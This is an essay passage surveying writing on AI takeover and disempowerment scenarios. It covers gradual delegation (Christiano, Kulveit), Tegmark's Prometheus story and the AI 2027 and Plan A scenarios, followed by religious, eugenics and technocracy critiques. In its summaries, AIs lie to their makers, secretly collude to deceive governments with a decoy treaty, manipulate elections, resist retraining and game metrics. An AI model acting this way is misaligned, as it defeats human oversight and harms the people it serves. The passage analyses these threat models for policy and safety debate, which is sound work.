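A country can also lose control of its government without anyone plotting a coup. Wiener and Asimov had both described people who leave their decisions to machines, and Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included the slow erosion of human potential or values through evolutionary pressure. Christiano's "What failure looks like" (2019) proposed a specific mechanism. Machine learning improves whatever people can measure. Reported crimes are easier to measure than safety, so an AI that runs a police force may discourage victims from reporting to lower the count. As AIs take over more of the work, measured results improve greatly, and people find it harder to notice what the measures leave out. In the second half of the essay, some AIs also learn to seek influence for its own sake, which can end in a sudden breakdown.

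In 2021 Andrew Critch described a version in which no particular AI is to blame. In his "production web", companies automate their management and then trade mostly with other automated companies, because people slow them down. A company that insists on human approval loses customers, and the others keep trading without it. Critch called such processes "robust agent-agnostic", meaning that they continue whoever carries them out, and aligning each AI with its owner would not stop them.

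*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and two colleagues, includes a similar account, in which authority passes to AI through many small decisions that each save time or money. Wang, one of the three, has since spoken out against a handover, but in the process the paper describes, a handover can happen without anyone approving it.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give the fullest treatment of gradual delegation in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because these systems need people to function. People also steer them deliberately, by voting or boycotting, but those methods work partly because others need their labour and money.

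Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and wages have made up roughly 60% of national income for over a century. People spend their wages on what they want, so companies make those things. If AI does the work, less money reaches households and companies have less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Workers might therefore feel most secure just before they lose their bargaining power.

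Ideas have also needed people to spread. A belief that ruined its followers usually died out with them, which limited how harmful a culture could become. AIs that write, recommend and read most of what a society produces would weaken this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes turned into in 2023. Users posted the conversations online, where they became training data, and a few lines of text could later bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little damage, but the character spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

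A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and has often had to give them schools or votes in return. Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to listen less to their citizens. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies might also listen less, while its AIs did the policing and predicted protests. Elections could continue, but politicians would ask AIs which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones meant.

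Taxing AI and paying everybody an income can ease one of these problems but worsen another, because people then depend entirely on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major company decisions AIs make, restricting what AIs may own, and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They regard such restrictions mostly as stopgaps, because a country that adopts them alone may fall behind, and they admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

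One reply is that a peaceful loss of power could be good. The British aristocracy lost its influence during the Industrial Revolution, yet few aristocrats became poor and most other people eventually gained. AIs may have interests that deserve weight, and people could live on property and investments, as pensioners do now. Each person is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, but the law still protects them.

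Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might be comfortable, and even richer than today, but still consider this "an enormous loss of human potential" because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends of its own choosing. They also doubt that the comfort would last. AI companies might outbid people for land and energy, so a pension that once looked generous could become too small to cover heating. They cite the same aristocrats as evidence for their own view, since owning most of the land did not keep them in power.

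The comparison with pensioners is weaker than it looks, because pensioners vote and the people who make and enforce pension law expect to grow old themselves. AIs would have no such reason to protect human property. The point about AIs' interests is stronger, but it supports giving them rights more than it supports letting them decide everyone else's rights. Someone who values only comfort could accept the bargain if it were secure. The dispute would then be about self-government again, as it was between Amodei and the supporters of a handover.

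The gradual account also has a weak point. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that such scenarios assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose their power. But unemployed voters might elect a government that closes data centres, or a failing state might be unable to keep the electricity on. Either could interrupt the process before it became irreversible, though the interruption might itself be harmful.

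### Why these routes came late

For each route, about 15 years or more passed between an early mention and the work that made it a main subject.

| Route | An early mention | A work that made it a main subject |
|---|---|---|
| State project | Shulman, 2009 | *Situational Awareness*, 2024 |
| Treaty | Hibbard, 2003 | "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", 2019 |
| Coup | Caplan, 2008 | "AI-Enabled Coups", 2025 |
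| Gradual delegation | Bostrom, 2002 | "What failure looks like", 2019 |

Belief in fast takeoff, the most familiar explanation for why these routes were taken up late, accounts well for gradual delegation but poorly for the others. If an AI could go from a laboratory to world power in a week, nobody would have time to negotiate a treaty or become dependent on it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom concentrated on sudden takeovers, and Christiano, who expected slower change, worked out the slow alternative. But Shulman and Armstrong also assumed an intelligence explosion, and they discussed a state project, a treaty and permanent totalitarianism in one short paper. The prospect of a sudden leap in power would make a race or a coup worth the risk.

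Writers on AI risk may also have been too far from government to think much about a government project. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that most of his friends in San Francisco "simply haven't considered the possibility" of one, and that most agreed it was obvious once they did. This suggests they had overlooked the idea rather than rejected it, though his friends are a small sample. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, similarly complains that fears of malicious superintelligence and killer robots have overshadowed political and economic dangers.

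But some people had made the connection early. The forum thread *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote in 2010 about a discussion at West Point, the American military academy, where the consensus was that the government would not try to prevent advanced AI because a foreign power might then build it first. Greg Brockman's 2017 plan for OpenAI also ended in a government project. Until recently, though, there was little to add to the idea.

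The best explanation for the delay is that no working system existed. In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong could describe the ingredients of advanced AI only as skilled researchers and computing hardware. By 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues knew that it took enormous data centres, filled with chips that very few companies can make. The proposals for sabotage and verification both depend on these facts, because inspectors can count the chips, and states can find the data centres by satellite and hit them with missiles. Davidson's secret loyalties scenario likewise depends on the assumption that armies and ministries will buy trained models from a few companies.

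ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave writers a system to reason about and also got the attention of governments, so either change could explain the work of 2024 and 2025. *AGI and Lock-in* and the work of Christiano and Critch came before ChatGPT. However, Christiano's mechanism came from machine learning, which by 2019 worked well enough to show how an AI can raise its score without doing what its designers intended. Belief in a fast takeoff probably also delayed the study of gradual delegation. Writers' distance from government may help explain why so few people worked on the other routes. Shulman contributed to the 2009 paper, the 2011 paper and *AGI and Lock-in*, and Finnveden co-wrote both *AGI and Lock-in* and the report on coups.

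## Scenario stories from Life 3.0 to AI 2027

Someone can argue that competition will push governments to rely on AI without naming a government, a contract or a year. A dated story needs those details, such as an official signing the contract in October, and it has to give everyone who might have objected a reason not to. *AI 2027*, the best-known story of this kind, fits a state project, a treaty, the threat of a coup and the gradual delegation of government into about three years.

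### Prometheus and the Omega Team

*Life 3.0* (2017), by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, opens with an earlier and simpler example. The Omega Team, a small group inside a technology company, builds an AI called Prometheus and keeps it secret even from their colleagues. In "The Last Invention of Man" (2017), a version published in the science magazine *Nautilus*, most of the staff consider the Omegas dreamers who are always decades from success, and indulge them partly because their work brings the company prestige.

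Prometheus improves its own design, then earns money on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The Omegas worry that it might escape through code hidden in a product, so they reject computer games and sell animated films, which can't easily carry such code. The films, chosen for safety, make the Omegas rich and lead them into the media business and toward political power.

Impett summarises the rest of the plot in *Prometheus Wired*. Prometheus feeds its inventions to human researchers a little at a time, which sets off a technology boom. It manipulates elections through online media and finally brings about a world state run by the company. Voters help create this state without knowing who is behind the news they read, and they can't take the power back because they don't know that anyone has taken it. A small group of employees ends up ruling the world with an obedient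 AI, though Tegmark thought Prometheus would break free sooner or later.

The secrecy is the hardest part to believe, because the Omegas have to run a film studio, a news business and several technology firms without any member selling the story to a newspaper or any tax inspector questioning how the films are made.

Later in the book, Tegmark lists twelve possible aftermaths of the race to build superintelligence.

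| Aftermath | What happens | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | People and machines live side by side under property law | No single ruler |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI runs society by strict rules that most people accept | The AI |
| Egalitarian utopia | People abolish property and everyone has an income | People |
| Gatekeeper | An AI interferes only to prevent another superintelligence | The AI on that question, people on the rest |
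| Protector god | An AI looks after people but hides so well that many doubt it exists | The AI |
| Enslaved god | People confine a superintelligence and use what it invents | Whoever controls it |
| Conquerors | AI takes control and gets rid of people | The AI |
| Descendants | AIs gradually replace people, who see them as worthy heirs | The AIs |
| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some people alive, rather like zoo animals | The AI |
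| 1984 | A surveillance state permanently prevents superintelligence | Human rulers |
| Reversion | People return to a pre-industrial way of life | People |
| Self-destruction | Humanity dies out before anyone builds a superintelligence | Nobody |

An AI clearly governs people in three of these scenarios, as a benevolent dictator, protector god or zookeeper. The benevolent dictator divides the world into sectors, such as one for learning and one for religious life, and lets people choose where to live, an arrangement that would also fit Yudkowsky's Sysop. AIs are also in charge in the conqueror and descendant scenarios, but eventually they have no people left to govern. The Omegas' world is closest to the enslaved god scenario.

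Tegmark mostly described life in each aftermath and said less about how people would get there. A reader who wants to avoid the zookeeper scenario, for example, can't tell from his list which decision would lead to it.

### *AI 2027* up to the vote

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) tried to supply the decisions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, used to work at OpenAI. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it all away and started again. They also ran about 25 exercises in which people played out the events, and collected comments from more than 100 readers. Scott Alexander, who had wanted a Gardener to end all ruinous competition, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

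The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that uses each of its AIs to help build the next. By September 2027 it runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which think about 50 times as fast as people, so roughly a year of their work fits into a week. The American government steps in gradually:

- In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2. Someone in the cabinet suggests nationalising OpenBrain, but the President only adds security requirements to its military contract.
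- In May the contract requires security clearances, and OpenBrain sidelines or fires some staff who sympathise with AI safety, in case they leak secrets.
- In August the White House draws up plans to give OpenBrain its rivals' data centres and to bomb Chinese ones.
- In October a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo with evidence that Agent-4 is working against its makers. The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials.

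Agent-4 already handles OpenBrain's computer security and much of its daily work by the time the committee is formed. Congress issues subpoenas but never gets a seat on the committee. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but drops the idea after employees protest.

The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The evidence against it is circumstantial, and DeepCent, the Chinese company, is two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down in one ending and 6–4 to carry on in the other.

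### The race ending

If the committee carries on, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 gains power by being useful. It advises senators and generals, develops products and weapons, and makes sure the committee never sees a reason to stop. By mid-2028 it still needs permission for important decisions but almost always gets it. People probably had their last chance to keep control of their future in December 2027, though hardly anyone noticed at the time.

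Agent-5 gains influence because the officials already want to believe that it is safe and because it gives them better advice than anyone else can. AI 2027 argues that the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist.

In AI 2027, the American and Chinese AIs propose in 2029 to end the arms race by replacing themselves with Consensus-1, an AI that they will design together. Consensus-1 serves the two AIs, though both governments believe it will serve their countries. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons to free the land they live on for factories and solar panels. Until then, no government resigns, and leaders and managers keep doing their jobs, though they all know that the AIs could overpower them.

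### The slowdown ending

If the committee slows down, researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down and build a series of AIs whose reasoning people can read, at least at first. The government also takes more control. The President uses emergency powers to shut down the five closest American competitors and sell most of their computers to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The rival chief executives accept this partly because they join the project.

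Some of these people fantasise about taking over the world. To stop one another, they give the committee formal rules. It now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets the AIs' goals. Every member can read every conversation with the AIs, so nobody can secretly ask for help with a plot.

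These rules protect the members from each other much better than they protect outsiders. In March 2028 the committee decides how much the AI may help each presidential candidate, and gives both main parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly for fear that somebody would tell the press. When voters ask who controls the AIs, the Vice President, who is running for president, refers vaguely to a group of experts. When an opponent calls for Congress to take charge, the Vice President answers that Congress would be too slow, and wins the election.

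By this time the committee relies on AI for much of its thinking. Safer-4, the first superintelligence in this ending, comes with a case for its safety, but AIs wrote most of it. At a summit in June 2028, AIs in practice steer both sides, as Safer-4 advises American diplomats through earpieces and the Chinese consult their own AI on laptops.

### How the treaty AI gets its power

The following month DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, secretly tells Safer-4, which is on America's side, that it cares nothing for China and wants to make a deal. The two AIs agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources of space and that DeepCent-2 will let America have its way on Earth. They also write a decoy peace treaty to show the public. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, but China's leaders hear only about the decoy.

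Consensus-1 will enforce the deal. It puts the treaty's terms above any later order or attempt to retrain it. Both countries gradually replace their chips with new ones that can run only treaty-abiding AIs. They don't have to find every old chip, because once most of the chips on both sides run such AIs, a government would have to fight its own AIs before it could attack the other country.

Consensus-1 thus gains final authority over war between the two powers through a treaty that both governments approve and both publics welcome. Only a few people in Washington know the treaty's real terms. Two years later, the AIs help overthrow the Chinese government in a bloodless coup, and a world government forms that is called the United Nations and is obviously controlled by the United States.

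*AI 2027* never explains how a committee is supposed to control the AIs if an AI puts a treaty above all orders. Presumably the treaty leaves most matters open and the committee decides those. But the committee couldn't later override the treaty, and neither could any future president.

Kokotajlo and colleagues end by asking who rules, and they find two answers plausible. A split committee of ten to twenty people, most of them unelected, might give up power to Congress, which might eventually return it to the public. Or some members might purge the others and keep power, probably for good. Kokotajlo and colleagues suspect the struggle would be over by 2028, before most people knew about it. The good ending therefore depends on the committee choosing to give up more power than anyone has ever had.

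### Stories without a committee

Rudolf Laine's "A History of the Future", published in parts in early 2025, continues to 2040 and has AI gradually take on the work of government. The story has no single decisive day like that of the 6–4 vote. This is probably closer to how governments adopt software, but it makes the story harder to use as a warning, because each step looks about as harmless as the last.

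Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* has five scenarios instead of one or two, so that officials can test a policy against all of them. Having five also makes readers less likely to mistake any of them for a forecast. In one scenario, investors become reluctant to pay for giant data centres, and a European company nearly catches up with the American and Chinese leaders. Governments then agree on a voluntary framework for biological security, which gives no power to an AI. The Centre consulted the *AI 2027* team, among others, while writing the scenarios.

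*AI 2027* gives OpenBrain a comfortable lead over its American rivals. By early 2026 the industry no longer looked like that, and in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) two rivals are only a month behind. This story also has a Consensus-1, which governs more openly than the one in *AI 2027*. A commenter on the forum version describes it as an "Earth-ruling superintelligence" with a robotic police force. Consensus-1 caps one AI's share of space at 25% and another's at 50%, and people and their companies can trade in the rest.

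### The plan for 2040

Kokotajlo's group wanted neither ending of *AI 2027*. In July 2026 the group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, which it describes as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and openly during that time. They would publish everything except the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

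The deal doesn't require the two countries to trust each other. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander, who contributed some of the writing but speaks only for himself, explains that the countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips and track down about 98.5% of the existing ones. These would go to data centres that each side could inspect. In the mid-2030s, the countries would pause AI development when AIs were about as capable as the best human experts, and use millions or billions of those AIs to work on alignment.

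The group prefers this to a permanent halt because it expects any treaty to fall apart eventually, as the arms-control treaties between America and Russia did after about thirty years. A secret project might also use the missing 1.5% of chips to build a superintelligence after a decade or more. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes the group's estimates that, before 2040, there is about a 10% chance that a secret project reaches very advanced AI undetected and about a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or seriously weakens.

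The group's Plan A also ends with a handover. Around 2040, once people are very sure that the AIs are fully aligned, they give the AIs what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep the "policy layer" for themselves. The American president still makes everyday decisions, but if someone staged a coup and ordered a nuclear attack for no reason, an AI would refuse. The handover is meant to guard against bad people once misaligned AIs are no longer a threat.

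This grants the AIs much less power than Consensus-1 gets by trickery, but the limits are unclear. Launching missiles belongs to the sovereignty layer and setting bus fares belongs to the policy layer, but a naval blockade could belong to either. If the AIs decide which questions are theirs, they also have the final say on the rest.

*A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* notes that the plan discusses the handover only in an epilogue. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, treats the handover as the plan's long-term aim, but says the team behind the plan is careful not to say it would be wise. The team has reason to be cautious, since the epilogue also covers how to divide up space, and Alexander reports that they worried about putting off policymakers in Washington.

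People would also have less bargaining power by then, for the reasons Kulveit and colleagues gave. Only 8% of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, and the rest can live on a dividend from the state.

### Forecasts that moved back to 2027

*AI 2027* has needed several corrections to its dates. When it appeared in April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In July they added a year and a half to their median estimate for when AI could do all of a leading company's coding. Many readers remembered only the title, so in November they added a note to prevent misunderstandings.

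The forecasts then moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought his median for that coding milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Kokotajlo said he felt afraid, sad and angry.

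Their main evidence was a study of Anthropic by METR, the evaluator that had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined set of tests. METR guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. That makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which is five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*.

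The 80% is openly a guess. Under different assumptions about how hard the test questions are, the 1.9 could be anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and at 1.1 there is hardly any acceleration to explain. METR also argued that a change in the growth rate of computing power could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report leaves out the detailed evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many sceptics remain.

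If the forecast is right, superhuman AI researchers might arrive before Plan A's inspectors could check on them, because Alexander estimated that the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to get ready. Governments could begin with a cruder check, such as having inspectors confirm that the chips are switched off, but that would cost far more.

The new evidence also covers only the speed of research, so it makes the story's technical timetable look more plausible but doesn't make its secret treaty or 6–4 vote any more likely.

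### Vivid detail and missing steps

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be broken off. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high because the invasion made the break easier to imagine, even though an invasion is only one of the ways the break could happen.

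*AI 2027* is full of such details. If a story has 20 steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about a 12% chance. This makes the exact story unlikely, but it counts less against the ending, because other sequences could lead to the same ending. For example, the theft of Agent-2 matters mainly because it keeps a rival close behind OpenBrain, and the later story shows that American companies could do that just as well.

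Speed is harder to change without affecting the politics. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outdoing everyone at everything within a year. *AI 2027* says this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At the fastest pace it would take about ten weeks, and there might be no committee. At the slowest it would take five years, long enough for at least one presidential election and two congressional elections. Ten people would then be much less likely to settle the matter in a few tense meetings.

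The detail does help critics find weak steps. *AI 2027 Response* questions whether Agent-4 would risk building a successor it might fail to control, and whether Agent-5 would bother to bargain with a much weaker Chinese AI. It also objects that the story leaves out powerful American companies, a gap the authors themselves filled in 2026. Critics could not have made such specific objections to Bostrom's takeover scenario, which names neither the AI nor the people around it.

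Other gaps are political. Roughly six and a half billion people live outside America and China, and in *AI 2027* their governments protest, hold summits and watch. Plan A would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them if the deal collapsed. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this treats the host countries as convenient locations. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which make chips or chipmaking machines, would also want something in return for their cooperation. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why the American government never takes over the companies, since it has the legal power to do so and the public dislikes them.

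Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that their task is impossible and compare it to predicting how a third world war would go. They argue that it is still worth trying, just as it is worthwhile for the American military to simulate wars over Taiwan. They offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. They also wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending, and invited both companies to describe what they want, even in just ten pages. In a postscript to the 2040 plan, which *What Plan A Cannot Verify* quotes, they ask critics to compare it with real alternatives rather than a "hazy but pleasant fantasy". Kokotajlo told Axios that people in power probably wouldn't listen, but that it was still good to recommend the right thing to them.

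It is fair to ask critics of a plan for an alternative, because governments have to choose some policy on AI, even if that policy is to leave it alone. *AI 2027* is a forecast, so its critics don't need to offer an alternative. Someone who shows that Agent-5 would never have made its deal with the Chinese AI has found a fault in the forecast, even if they can't say what would have happened instead.

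## Critics who see technocracy or religion in the idea

Kokotajlo's critics mostly argue about whether particular events in his story would happen. Other critics object to the whole idea of a superintelligent ruler. Some think its believers took it from religion, some trace it to eugenics, and some see in it an old wish to replace politics with expertise. The argument has spread beyond universities. In September 2026 President Trump attacked effective altruists by name. They try to calculate how to do the most good, and many of them want to slow AI down. Soon afterwards, *Effective Altruism, AI, and Heresy* (Johnson 2026) described them and their allies as a movement "centered on the millenarian arrival of a Machine God".

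### An inherited apocalypse

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a much fuller case in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world with popular books by technologists such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The religious writers felt out of place in a world they thought was corrupt. They expected God to intervene and make a new world, where the saved would live in perfect bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil were similarly dissatisfied with ageing bodies and slow brains. They expected intelligent machines to transform the world, and people to live on in it as software.

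Geraci concluded that the technologists had inherited this pattern from religion. A critic who dismisses superintelligence on these grounds must also assume that people who inherit a belief this way have no good evidence for it.

The pattern also fits some accounts of machine rule much better than others. Yudkowsky's Sysop would arrive suddenly, end war and offer everyone a new life as an upload. Hanson was complaining about "a God to rule us all" as early as 2008. But the researchers who describe gradual disempowerment expect people to lose their jobs and influence slowly, with no sudden break and no saved few. Treaty proposals that rely on inspectors to count chips also have no obvious parallel in the Book of Revelation.

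Even a perfect fit with a religious pattern would not settle whether a belief is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked such theories partly because they looked like Genesis. In the 1960s astronomers detected radiation left over from the early universe, which persuaded most physicists that Lemaître had been broadly right. Glaciers are melting as the climate warms, even though warnings about climate change also describe a guilty way of life, a coming catastrophe and a chance of rescue.

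Geraci's comparison is still a good reason to watch how believers treat evidence. In 1954 the psychologist Leon Festinger and his colleagues studied a group that expected a great flood on 21 December. When no flood came, some members became keener to win converts. O'Sullivan sees something similar in AI in his *Noema* essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025). Researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century, and have repeatedly pushed the date back. He argues that such a date is near enough to justify huge investments and far enough away to put off accountability. This description was fair for a long time, but forecasters have recently been moving their dates closer, and the AI Futures Project publishes its revisions whether they make the date earlier or later.

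Some of the people critics call prophets also dislike religious language about AI. Amodei wrote in 2024 that it was dangerous to see practical technological goals in religious terms, and in 2026 he warned against thinking about AI's risks in a quasi-religious way.

But avoiding religious language is not enough if the imagined ruler still has the qualities of a god. An AI that made three million decisions a day about benefits, permits and medical treatment, and got only one in 10,000 wrong, would have an excellent record but would still wrong 300 people every day. They would need somewhere to appeal, and somebody other than the AI would have to hear them. A writer who imagines a perfect ruler can leave out the appeals court, though it is one of the parts of government people would most need under an excellent ruler that still made mistakes.

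### From eugenics to effective altruism

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former member of one of the movements they now criticise, gave a different history in a 2024 paper that grouped seven overlapping movements under the acronym TESCREAL. Transhumanists want technology to improve human bodies and minds radically, and Extropians were the first organised transhumanist group. Singularitarians concentrate on the intelligence explosion, and Cosmists hope to spread through space and re-engineer it. The last three are Rationalists, who try to reason better; effective altruists; and longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future. Torres said in Truthdig's public conversation *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that they needed the acronym because listing every movement that someone like Bostrom had joined or influenced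 made the paper unmanageable.

Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children, also developed transhumanism. If people could breed the best possible humans, they reasoned, why not go on to a superior species?
2. Transhumanists and the movements close to them made AGI a goal.
3. The eugenicists' attitudes, including racism and contempt for disabled people, are still widespread among those who build AGI.
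4. The resulting systems therefore harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while their builders use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability, as DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* puts it on behalf of the institute that Gebru founded.

The first step has good support. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards. The second is at least partly right, since Hassabis looked for DeepMind's first big investor at Yudkowsky's Singularity Summit. The third is harder to establish. Bostrom apologised in 2023 for a racist email he had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, and Torres has collected many other examples, but examples alone cannot show how common an attitude is. The fourth step may not depend on the others, because a company could sell the same biased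 hiring software purely for profit, with no influence from transhumanism.

Eugenicists also developed much of modern statistics. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", introduced the idea of correlation, and hospitals still use it despite that history. People can also accept one of the seven sets of ideas without the rest. For example, an effective altruist may worry that AI will kill everyone but have no wish to upload their mind to a computer.

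The history of eugenics is more relevant to the question of who has the right to rule. Eugenicists treated intelligence as a single quantity and thought that people with more of it should decide the future of those with less. Anyone who wants an AI to govern because it is cleverer than people is reasoning in a similar way. But the writers whom Gebru and Torres criticise have mostly rejected this reasoning. Bostrom and Yudkowsky fear superintelligence because, they argue, a mind can be extremely intelligent and have terrible goals.

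Yudkowsky and others want to stop AI from taking over, but Torres said in the conversation with Gebru that they hope for the same digital future as those who want to hurry towards superintelligence, if it goes well. In Torres's view, the two groups disagree mainly about the chance of disaster. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, applies this argument to "successionists", who think AI is humanity's rightful heir. Torres considers the label misleading because it draws attention away from a larger group who reject AI heirs but still want transformed, posthuman versions of people to replace the human species.

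The Sysop scenario is close to what Torres describes, although it would let anyone refuse to upload and stay on Old Earth. Torres doubts that such choices would remain free in practice. For example, if uploaded people thought a thousand times faster and did all the well-paid work, staying human might be about as free a choice as refusing to use money.

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that the movement has become too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and wants humanists to lead instead. The article appeared on 19 November, the day Anthropic went public. Gebru had already complained that Anthropic received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists.

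Calculations that many effective altruists take seriously can make people open to a handover. Suppose the future could hold either ten billion people or a trillion AIs that are each ten times as happy. If everyone's happiness counts equally, the second future is 1,000 times as good. Dan Hendrycks warned in the same magazine that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a universe of blissful AIs.

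Defenders can reply that similar calculations also give effective altruists a strong reason to prevent extinction, and that effective altruists have paid for much of the research on keeping AI under control. They also don't have to accept the calculation, which requires the extra assumptions that AIs can be happy and that creating a happy being is as good as sparing an existing one. But whatever their philosophy, people who own shares in an AI company, or hope to work for one, have a conflict of interest and are poorly placed to judge whether it should stop.

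### Government without politics

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi criticised the science-fiction origins of superintelligence in their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, but their main argument is about government. They start by observing that nobody can run a large society without simplifying it. A finance minister sees an inflation rate, not every price in every shop. Each simplification discards information that usually matters more to some people than to others.

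One of their examples is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Buyers there relied on a few official grades instead of inspecting every load. If the top grade allowed 2% dirt, a warehouse could buy one bushel with 5% dirt at a low price, mix it with three bushels that contained 1%, and sell all four as top grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how, because the system looked technical and neutral.

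Officials also have to choose between goals that have no common measure, such as speed and fairness. Better software can help them see the consequences, but according to Farrell and Shalizi, it will not remove the political difficulty. People would still argue about an AI's simplifications, perhaps more bitterly, because they might be unable to say in ordinary words what the AI had left out.

Governments sometimes measure unlike things on one scale. The US Department of Transportation has recently valued each death it prevents at a little over $13 million. By that measure, a $20 million crash barrier is worth building if it should save two lives, but not if it should save only one. An AI could make this calculation for every road in the country. But the $13 million comes largely from studies of how much extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs, and using their wages to decide how much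 to spend on a child's safety is a political choice. An AI ruler would have to make thousands of choices like this. Even the designers of CEV would have to decide how to weigh strong wishes against weak ones.

A companion essay, *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* (Farrell, 2026), connects this to the Department of Government Efficiency, through which Elon Musk cut the American civil service in 2025. People who expect AGI soon tend to picture a bureaucracy as a machine for carrying out orders from the top, and to see disobedient officials as the fault to fix. On this view, AI would be an ideal replacement for them. Others who want a more effective civil service would give its staff more freedom to respond to the public. Both groups may buy the same software, but they disagree about whom the government should answer to.

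One of Farrell and Shalizi's premises has become harder to defend. With Alison Gopnik and James Evans, they argued in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that it is a mistake to see large models as intelligent agents, and that such models are more like libraries or markets. Sixteen months after the paper was published, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the comparison with a library does not account for that. However, their argument about politics does not depend on this premise, because even a superintelligent agent that set road budgets would have to put a value on a life.

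The historian Jill Lepore traces this wish for neutral government further back. The Kirkus review of her 2026 book, *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, describes the Technocracy movement of the 1920s, which held that scientists and engineers should govern because only they understood modern industry. Its leader, Howard Scott, wanted to replace money with certificates that measured energy. The movement peaked early in the Great Depression and lost much of its following after newspapers reported that Scott had exaggerated his engineering career. Musk's grandfather was one of its leaders in Canada, a coincidence that proves nothing about Musk.

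Lepore uses "artificial state" to mean the digital systems that governments and companies use to automate and control public debate. In Harvard's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of 'the artificial state'* (2026), she says that machines only appear to run it, while a handful of billionaires steer it. She told Hedges (2026), in an interview also called *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, that it grew largely by accident in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, but that a few men now want to replace democratic states with it. On this view, an AI ruler would mostly be a disguise for its owners, and people who want the power back should look for it among the people who run the companies.

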